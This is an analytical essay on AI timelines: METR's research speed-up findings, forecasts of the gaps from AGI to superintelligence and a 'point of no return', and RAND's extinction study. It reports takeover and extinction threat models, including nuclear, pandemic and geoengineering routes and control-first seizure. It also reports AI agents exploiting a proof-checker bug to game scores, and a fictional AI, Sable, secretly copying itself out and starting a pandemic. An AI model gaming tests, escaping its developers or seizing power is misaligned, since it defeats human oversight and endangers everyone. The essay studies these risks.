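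The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that since October 2025, the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this number very uncertain.

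In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, Anthropic employees thought that the newest internal AI model made them up to 12 times as productive. Even if the true figure is much lower, the contrast with a twofold speed-up shows why labour and progress need separate terms in the model. Making every researcher several times faster may not speed up research by the same factor if they all wait for the same computers or try the same ideas.

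METR's findings surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They moved their forecasts earlier, but couldn't decide which part of the model had been wrong.

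These findings show that AI can speed up AI research a good deal while people are still in charge of it, but not whether later doublings will keep getting shorter. AI's share of Anthropic's research was growing during the same year, which would speed up progress even if β were larger than λ. The balance between λ and β would decide whether progress kept accelerating only once AI did all the research and its share could rise no further.

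The measurement could be off in either direction. Infobae reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

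### How far it is from AGI to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *The Problem* argues that AI with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence, partly because the gap between them is small. It argues that human ability is nowhere near the limit of what is possible, so there is no reason for AI to stop there. In about a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch without seeing any human games, could beat everyone after three days.

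The institute gives biological reasons too. Evolution didn't design brains for science, and the width of the human birth canal limits how large they can grow. Giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers, or the AI itself, can redesign software far more quickly than anyone can redesign a brain.

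Commenters objected to a passage in the essay suggesting that AI almost always far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One replied that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and other things, unless "very soon" could mean up to ten years. A defender of the essay agreed that the passage was exaggerated and suggested saying that within a few years of AI reaching a professional standard, people usually can't compete.

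The commenter replied that if roughly human-level AI existed for several years first, anyone building superintelligence would do so in a very different world, with that AI available to help. Another commenter said that the essay effectively relied on a very fast takeoff and should have mentioned the intervening years, even if its authors thought those years wouldn't save anyone.

Another defender replied that a slower takeoff wouldn't remove the main difficulty. In the defender's analogy, a city that raises a dragon must control it once it can burn the city down, and experience with a baby dragon may not carry over, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. That could well be true, but it is a reason to doubt that the gap would be useful, not a reason to expect it to be short.

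Go is also an unusually favourable example for the institute's argument, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and find out immediately who won. This isn't possible for most of the work on the way to superintelligence. The unevenness of AI's abilities is a stronger reason to expect a short gap.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The first is to keep scaling up computing power, model size and data. This route is the easiest to predict because forecasters can extend past trends. Even if individual AIs stopped improving at human level, developers could run millions or billions of them at much higher speed.

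Falling costs would make that easier. If the cost of running AI fell by a factor of four each year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Another route is a new paradigm, such as a new kind of model or training method. This route is the hardest to predict. It could bring a sudden jump in ability, or researchers could spend years looking for the right idea.

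Superintelligence could also emerge from groups of AGIs that divide up the work, as people do in companies and markets. Unlike a human boss, an AGI running an organisation could in effect talk to every employee, so it wouldn't need layers of managers. But human groups benefit from their members' different skills, and it isn't clear how much a group of identical models would gain by working together.

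In recursive self-improvement, the fourth route, an AI can rewrite its own code or produce data that makes the next model better. The game-playing system AlphaZero produced such data by searching for good moves, then learned from what it found. Groups of AIs can also become more efficient by specialising, then use the resources they save to grow larger and specialise further.

The report also lists seven obstacles, and considers it an open question whether each would stop progress or only slow it down.

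- Developers may run out of good text to train on before 2030. Simulations and data made by AI could replace it, although models get worse if developers carelessly train them on their own output again and again.
- Further scaling may need more money, energy and chips than the world can supply. Income from AI could pay for some of this, and more efficient AI would need less.
- Large neural networks trained in the current way may not be enough. If so, AI weaker than AGI could still help people look for something better.
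- Research may get harder as the field matures.
- AI that has learned mostly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity. Large groups of such AIs might still achieve more than people do.
- Developers may be unable to tell whether a new system is really better once it surpasses them. AI can help to write and mark the tests, but nobody yet knows how to test general ability far above human level.
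- Governments may slow AI down on purpose after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries pushes the other way.

The fourth obstacle is that research gets harder as a field advances, which β represents in the simple model. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost after little more than a year. Genewein and colleagues conclude that harder research may be only a minor friction, provided that AI becomes a useful researcher in the first place. They add that this conclusion applies only to the thinking, since AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

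The difficulty of testing could do more to lengthen the later gaps, because testing gets harder as AI moves beyond human level. In one study, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A developer who relied on the scores alone would have mistaken this for rapid progress. If the same thing happened in a self-improvement loop, the AI would get better at passing tests without becoming more capable. That would delay superintelligence, but it could also leave the developer with a system whose real abilities nobody knew.

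### Slow experiments and the final gap

The simple model treats progress as one quantity, but a superintelligence might have to do very different work from an AI researcher before it could threaten humanity. If that work included developing new weapons, it might require laboratory experiments, and greater intelligence wouldn't make cells or chemicals react faster.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to measure how much intelligence helps with this kind of work. An agent in his model chooses which idea to test next, and its intelligence is the chance that it picks the best one available instead of picking at random. When most ideas are good, even a random choice usually works, so intelligence makes little difference. When good ideas are very rare, an agent that chooses well 90% of the time makes progress nine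 times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, which is the largest advantage it can have however hard the problem is.

For example, if one idea in ten is good, the cleverer agent picks a good one 91% of the time and the other agent 19% of the time, so the cleverer one is nearly five times as fast. If half of all ideas are good, the cleverer agent is only about 1.7 times as fast.

Luuk simulated searches in digital and physical settings, with each physical test taking 100 times as long as a digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. He concludes that a superintelligence could do physical research far faster than people because it would waste fewer experiments, but that the research could still take a long time because the AI would have to wait for each experiment to finish.

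Some of this result comes from the model's assumption that testing takes every agent the same time. A cleverer scientist might design a quicker experiment, run many experiments at once or replace some with simulations. The simulations also don't show that the problems where intelligence helps most are always slow. In a digital search with quick tests and nine useless ideas for every real one, the cleverer agent was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. Luuk accepts that his argument is weaker in purely digital fields.

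That exception covers a lot of AI research. Training runs take time and computing power, but AI researchers can do most of their work on a computer. The slowness of physical experiments therefore lengthens the gap between superintelligence and existential danger more than it lengthens the gap between AGI and superintelligence. This is probably the best argument for the second premise, because it explains why progress towards the last milestone could slow down just when AI research is going fastest.

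In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, growth would spread in a similar order, with rapid progress in AI followed by rapid progress in other technologies and then a rapid expansion of industry. They expect more acceleration in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, than in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development and particle physics.

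But they don't expect the slower fields to stay slow for long. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. They think that once the two totals are similar, a century's worth of technological progress could happen in under ten years. A weapon that would have taken people 30 years to develop might then take about three. That is long compared with a few months of software progress, but not compared with the time it takes to negotiate and enforce a treaty.

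The physical limits matter only if the AI has to do something physical. If it could reach the point of no return by hacking computers and persuading people, nearly all the work would be digital, and the last gap could shrink along with the one before it.

Even a gap of several years might give people less time than it seems. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if technology speeds up and people don't, the effect is the same as slowing people down. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

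## What forecasters say about the gaps

Most AI forecasts give only arrival dates. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project also estimate the time between milestones, but they use different milestones, so their estimates are hard to compare.

### Alexander's quartiles

In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander gives a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile for most of his estimates. He thinks the true value has a 25% chance of being below the lower quartile and a 25% chance of being above the upper one. For AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, the three values are 2027, 2034 and 2045. He then estimates four gaps, which overlap because they all start when AGI arrives.

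The diffusion gap ends when AI actually does half of all knowledge-work jobs. Alexander gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than 10. He leaves out the upper quartile because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and an AGI could handle much of its own adoption, such as setting up software and training staff. Regulation accounts for nearly all of the probability he puts on more than 10 years.

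The superhuman gap ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, even if a different AI is best in each one. Alexander's quartiles for its length are 1, 4 and 10 years. In many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and he thinks the distance from expert to genius is smaller. But there is less training data at the top of the human range, and a true genius needs many skills and no disabling weakness. Because the median for this gap is shorter than for the diffusion gap, he expects AI to surpass the geniuses before ordinary AGI has finished spreading through the economy.

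The next gap ends with what he calls Bostromian superintelligence, an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. The quartiles for the length of this gap are 2, 10 and 50 years. New technology may depend on tinkering, in which many people have to use one generation of tools before anyone can see how to build the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a century of progress into a year. Alexander replies that technology has already sped up by many orders of magnitude, since people now discover more in a year than they did in the century after 4100 BC.

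Alexander's quartiles for the last gap, which ends at the point of no return, are 3, 10 and 50 years. He thinks reaching this point probably takes either widespread superhuman AI or Bostromian superintelligence that has spread to some extent. He calls the numbers a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine his other estimates.

His uncertainty grows more than his median does. From the superhuman gap to the last two gaps, his median rises from 4 years to 10, his upper quartile from 10 to 50, and his lower quartile only from 1 to 2 or 3. Someone who shares these views should expect a fairly long time between AGI and the point of no return, but also take seriously a one-in-four chance that it will be less than three years.

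The second premise of the sequencing argument is that each gap is longer than the last. Whether the numbers support it depends on which of his milestones counts as superintelligence. If AI smarter than the top geniuses counts, superintelligence typically comes about four years after AGI, and the point of no return some years after that. If only Bostromian superintelligence counts, it has the same median as the point of no return, so there may be no gap between the two.

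### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project publishes a separate forecast for each of its forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, usually expects the earliest dates, and Eli Lifland expects later ones. They forecast three main milestones: the automated coder, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and ASI. TED-AI, which the group also calls AGI, matches the best human experts at nearly everything.

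When the AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. The project's April 2026 update moved both about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. It also moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

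The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. According to a reader's comment on the August update, the AI Futures Project's forecast page listed Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI as November 2028. The method that has half the weight in his automated coder forecast gave October 2027. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, according to the project.

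Lifland gave a median of 2036 for ASI in Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The interview came before the April update, which moved his other dates earlier, so he would probably give an earlier date for ASI now.

According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, the forecasters moved to later dates in 2025 more because they improved their model than because of new evidence. With their median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. That estimate fell partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug. The forecasters' April change was a response to evidence, mainly that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters had expected.

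Some newspapers treated the January dates as forecasts of human extinction. The Guardian's headline was that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The forecasts that had changed were for coding, AGI and superintelligence. Several articles also compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with a median from the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was.

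Kokotajlo has sometimes treated the dates of AGI and the point of no return as nearly the same. In November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030, and the project's history of his AGI forecasts lists this as an AGI median of 2030.

### Why the dates overstate the gaps

In Filan's interview, Lifland warns against estimating a gap by subtracting one median date from another. At the time, his median dates were about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for TED-AI, three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years.

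A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the automated coder has a 60% chance of arriving in 4 years and a 40% chance of arriving in 20. Once it exists, TED-AI has a 60% chance of following 1 year later and a 40% chance of following 10 years later. The median is 4 years for the coder and 1 year for the gap. But the chance that both steps are fast is only 60% of 60%, or 36%, and TED-AI's median arrival is 14 years away. Subtracting the coder's median from TED-AI's gives 10 years, even though the median gap is 1 year.

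Adding medians has the same problem. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and his median gap from AGI to the point of no return is 10 years. His median for the point of no return would be 2044 if early AGI always came with a short gap and late AGI with a long one, but it would be later if the date and the gap were unrelated, because both estimates have long right tails.

The forecasters aren't sure how the timing of AGI relates to the speed of takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's model, earlier AGI tends to go with a faster takeoff. Kokotajlo suspects the reverse may be true, because a late AGI would have vast amounts of computing power available when it arrived.

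### AI 2027's schedule

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes one possible future and dates each milestone. A fictional company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI better than any human AI researcher in August, an AI vastly better than any human researcher in November, and ASI in December. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down long enough to make its AI safe. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 (quoted in *My response to AI 2027*, a critical essay from 2025).

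In the story, extinction comes two and a half years after ASI, but people have almost none of that time to prevent it. Lifland told Filan that the point of no return comes in late 2027, at about the same time as ASI. The AI then spends 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories, because it loses little by waiting and wants to be sure it can survive without people. Lifland added that the authors hadn't thought very much about the exact timing.

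The forecast behind the story shows how gaps can stay short even when each step is much harder than the last. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) first estimates how long people would need for each step without AI's help and with no increase in training compute. They would probably need about 4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, another 19 to reach the vastly superhuman researcher, and another 95 to reach ASI.

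They then estimated that a superhuman coder would make research on AI software 5 times as fast, a superhuman researcher 25 times, a vastly superhuman researcher 250 times, and an ASI 2,000 times. The amount of work grew about fivefold from each step to the next, but the speed grew at least as much, so the median dates for the three later milestones were only four or five months apart, in July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028.

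The forecasters were also less certain about each later step. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, they thought the superhuman researcher had about a 90% chance of following within a year. Their 80% range for ASI ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Their range for how long the last step would take people without AI was 2.4 years to a million years.

### The estimates side by side

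| Forecaster | Gap starts with | Gap ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2026 | AGI: AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs (median 2034) | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AGI, same definition | AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AGI, same definition | AI that could advance technology by a century in a year | 25% under 2 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
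| Alexander, June 2026 | AGI, same definition | Point of no return: people have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate them | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder: AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers (median 2032) | TED-AI: AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% under about 1.25 years |
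| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder, same definition | ASI: AI twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional | 50% under 2 years, 80% under about 10 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Automated coder, same definition (median mid-2028 in April) | ASI, same definition | About 1 year with his settings in the model |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder: AI that does the best human coder's job faster and cheaply (assumed for March 2027) | ASI: AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 50% under about 1 year; 80% range from 3 months to over 70 years |
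| *AI 2027*, racing ending | ASI (December 2027) | Human extinction (mid-2030) | 2.5 years |

The AI Futures Project expects faster progress than the last column alone suggests. Its gaps start with an AI that has mastered only coding, while Alexander's start with an AI that can do nearly all office work. Lifland's two years therefore probably include more progress than Alexander's four years from AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses.

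Alexander also gives a later date than Lifland for an easier milestone. Alexander's median for AGI, which by his definition must be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, is 2034. As of April, Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was about mid-2033.

### What the forecasts leave out

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The forecasters admit they hadn't been clear about this before. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Some of the changes in their forecasts between updates could therefore reflect a change in what they were forecasting.

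The forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows AI down, which makes them less useful for judging the sequencing argument as a whole. The argument's fourth premise is that people will be strongly motivated to prevent their own destruction, and slowing AI down is one way they could do that. The forecasts estimate how much time people would have without a deliberate slowdown, but not how much time a slowdown would add.

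Alexander's estimates differ because he allows for regulation, especially in the diffusion gap. They combine how fast AI could progress with how fast people will let it spread, which may explain some of the difference between his long upper quartiles and the project's short medians.

### Surveys and prediction sites

Before these forecasts, most numbers for the gap came from surveys of researchers. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and others how long it would take to get from AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person to AI that greatly surpassed every human at most of them. The median answers were a 10% chance that it would take less than two years and a 75% chance of less than thirty. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions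 within thirty years of reaching human level. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so they are better treated as a record of researchers' past views.

Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The 69-year difference is longer than any of Alexander's upper quartiles for a gap, and most of it probably comes from the phrasing, since a machine that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job.

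On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, according to another reader's comment on the August update. This is close to Lifland's April forecast for TED-AI, although the two may not mean the same thing by AGI. The Metaculus median also covers only when AGI arrives, not how long people would have afterwards.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

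These estimates come from very few people, who influence each other. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, so his agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right.

Many of the model's inputs are judgements. The AI Futures Project's August update describes one simple method Kokotajlo uses to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. He estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

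The forecast date for the automated coder depends on today's speed-up from AI, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 times. Starting from 1.2 would delay the forecast to about spring 2029, and starting from 4 would bring it forward to about autumn 2027.

The model's original method, based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, was much more sensitive to its settings. One setting controlled whether each doubling of that length would be easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this setting alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

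The forecasters were encouraged that their three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. But they chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The gaps are harder to forecast than the first date. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland traced most of the difference between his takeoff forecast and Kokotajlo's to one number, for how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions. Kokotajlo had set it to 3.0 and Lifland to 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version lengthened the gap between the automated coder and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

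Forecasters' medians can even put the milestones slightly out of order. The reader who quoted Kokotajlo's median of November 2028 for TED-AI pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was a month later. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should already match them at AI research, so the medians can't be accurate to the month. One commenter on the April update first claimed to be between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked the numbers and found they were close to Lifland's, with an earlier date for the automated coder and a later one for TED-AI. The commenter admitted that these views weren't very stable.

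The forecasters may also pay more attention to short gaps than to long ones. Lifland told Filan that slower takeoffs were plausible but harder to analyse, and that they felt less pressing because people could deal with them later. Those priorities are sensible, but they have led to less study of the long gaps that the sequencing argument depends on.

Of these forecasters, only Alexander gives probabilities for the gap that ends at the point of no return, which is the gap that matters most for that argument. His estimate doesn't separately account for how hard it would be to overpower humanity or how strongly people would resist.

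## How hard it would be to kill everyone

The third premise of the sequencing argument is that killing humanity is much harder than doing even the best human work. If that is right, an AI could be superintelligent by anyone's definition and still lack the means to end humanity, and the last gap would not close until it had them.

People who argue about this premise often have different outcomes in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

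### Three levels of harm

A disaster caused by AI could kill many people, bring down civilisation or kill everyone. Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, but mass death or collapse is one only if the survivors can never recover. Killing half of the 8.3 billion people alive today would be by far the worst event in history, yet it would leave about as many people alive as there were in the mid-1970s.

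Civilisation could collapse with fewer immediate deaths than that, because cities depend on electricity, fuel and food from elsewhere. Many more people would die once those supplies stopped. The survivors would still have land, tools and books, so they could start rebuilding, though nobody knows how far they would get.

Extinction is much harder to bring about than either, partly because there are so many people.

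| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.15 billion |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 |

Raising the death toll from 99% of humanity to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point, but it requires killing 99 of every 100 survivors. Even that might not cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

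The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach. Some would live on remote islands or in polar settlements, and others would have gone into shelters or cut themselves off as soon as they heard what was happening. Disease spreads less easily when people are few and avoid each other, and a bomb kills few people in a sparsely populated area. People also adapt by moving or changing what they eat.

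The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting competition, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. A participant quoted in AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* said that perhaps the most common argument in the tournament against extinction by AI was how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone.

Humanity's record of surviving disasters is weaker evidence than it seems that killing everyone would be hard. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped people out if they had happened today. A hostile AI might also hunt down survivors, which plagues and volcanoes don't do.

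### RAND's search for a way to do it

RAND, which became known in the cold war for its strategies for preventing nuclear catastrophe, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer proposed the study after RAND (2024) had assessed AI for the US government as one of six possible global catastrophes, along with asteroids, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The new study, which he carried out with an engineer and a mathematician, dealt only with extinction.

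The three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a convincing scenario, since a single one would disprove the hypothesis. They ignored disasters that would leave survivors and asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try.

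RAND researchers looked first at nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways they considered that AI could bring about a nuclear war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could break into the control systems. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts could not reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

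The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat in his article, but the report says only that the team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely and couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is again the people who isolate themselves. After the pandemic, an AI would still have to find the remaining communities and kill them by some other means.

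The third scenario was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. Whoever attempted it would have to produce the gases on a huge scale and hide both the purpose and the effects from international monitoring.

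In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident. He describes each scenario as immensely challenging to carry out, but says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could one day kill everyone.

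That verdict is less reassuring than the starting hypothesis, which the team failed to confirm. Of the three methods, only nuclear weapons clearly fell short of causing extinction. The team also examined the methods mostly one at a time, and acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine them. If a second weapon could kill the survivors of a pandemic, the disease would not have to be so deadly. A small population that survived the attack might also die out in the next natural disaster, because it would have so few reserves.

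Apart from the goal, the requirements on RAND's list depend on more than intelligence. Persuasion is a mental skill, but control over factories and the ability to run without people depend on what machinery exists and who has connected AI to it. An AI could become far more intelligent without getting any closer to having either. That supports the third premise, and it suggests that the last gap depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of AI into actual use. If companies and armies hand over their physical systems to AI before superintelligence arrives, much of what RAND lists will already be in place.

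### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, thinks RAND measured the wrong thing. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their new subjects, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population.

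Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the comments below the reply, its author suggested that an AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. The AI would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years. On this view, the number of people who would survive a single attack is a poor measure of the danger, because the AI could kill the survivors later.

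The Rotterdam comparison makes taking control look too easy. The bombing came four days into an invasion by a large army, so the 0.01% leaves out most of the force behind the surrender. The Dutch also had reason to expect that most of them would survive the occupation. People who believed surrender meant extinction would have much less reason to give up. But an AI wouldn't have to announce a plan to kill everyone, and it might not have one at the time.

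The reply makes a stronger point about timing. RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone while people still ran the world and could fight back. If the AI took over first, nobody would be left to inspect the chemical plants or protect isolated communities, so RAND's obstacles would make little difference. The length of the last gap would then depend on how hard it was to take control, which might require few deaths or none. One commenter complained that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied methods of killing. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't support using the study to show that the last gap is long.

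The reply's other main objection is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The reply concedes that its own scenario is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it.

### What happens to the survivors of a takeover

An AI in control might not bother to hunt down people in remote places, who would pose no threat to it. AISafety.info argues that they would probably die anyway. An AI that didn't care about them could expand its industry without limit, covering the land with power stations and data centres and heating the whole planet, even its most remote islands, with their waste heat. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this is the most likely outcome. In "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect the AI to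 use up the Earth for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity in the process.

Others think that survival after a takeover would depend on small differences in the AI's goals. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years, and that on average about half of all people would die. He attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, another 5 to killing during the takeover or to secure it, and about 4 to AIs that have human deaths as a goal.

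Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion is fairly low because keeping people alive would require little of the AIs. He estimates that it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least this much motivation, whether because they cared about people themselves or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for sparing people. A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance at no more than 10–15%, and so would consider extinction far more likely.

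*John Clark Levin's Shortform* raises the objection that an AI is unlikely to kill billions of people and leave billions alive, because the survivors would fight back. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

These estimates are all based on the assumption that an AI with all the power could kill everyone, so none depends much on how hard that would be. They differ on whether the AI would want to.

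### Means nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to find methods that no human can foresee, so they think a list of known weapons can't show how safe people are. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 that has to fight a modern army. The regiment's officers could have listed every weapon they knew and still been unprepared for an air strike.

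Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what methods a superintelligence would use. They think people can predict who would win without predicting how, just as you can expect to lose to a much better chess player without knowing which moves they will make. If you could predict all of the other player's moves, you would be just as good. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a surprising move by a better player implies that the rules have some consequence you hadn't seen, and that it should change your view of who is winning.

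The book illustrates the idea with a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself out of its developer's computers, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. When it finishes training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved the hypothesis with Levent Alpöge in November 2026 and, as far as anyone knows, did not have the power to take over the world. So an AI can reach that level in mathematics without the rest of Sable's abilities.

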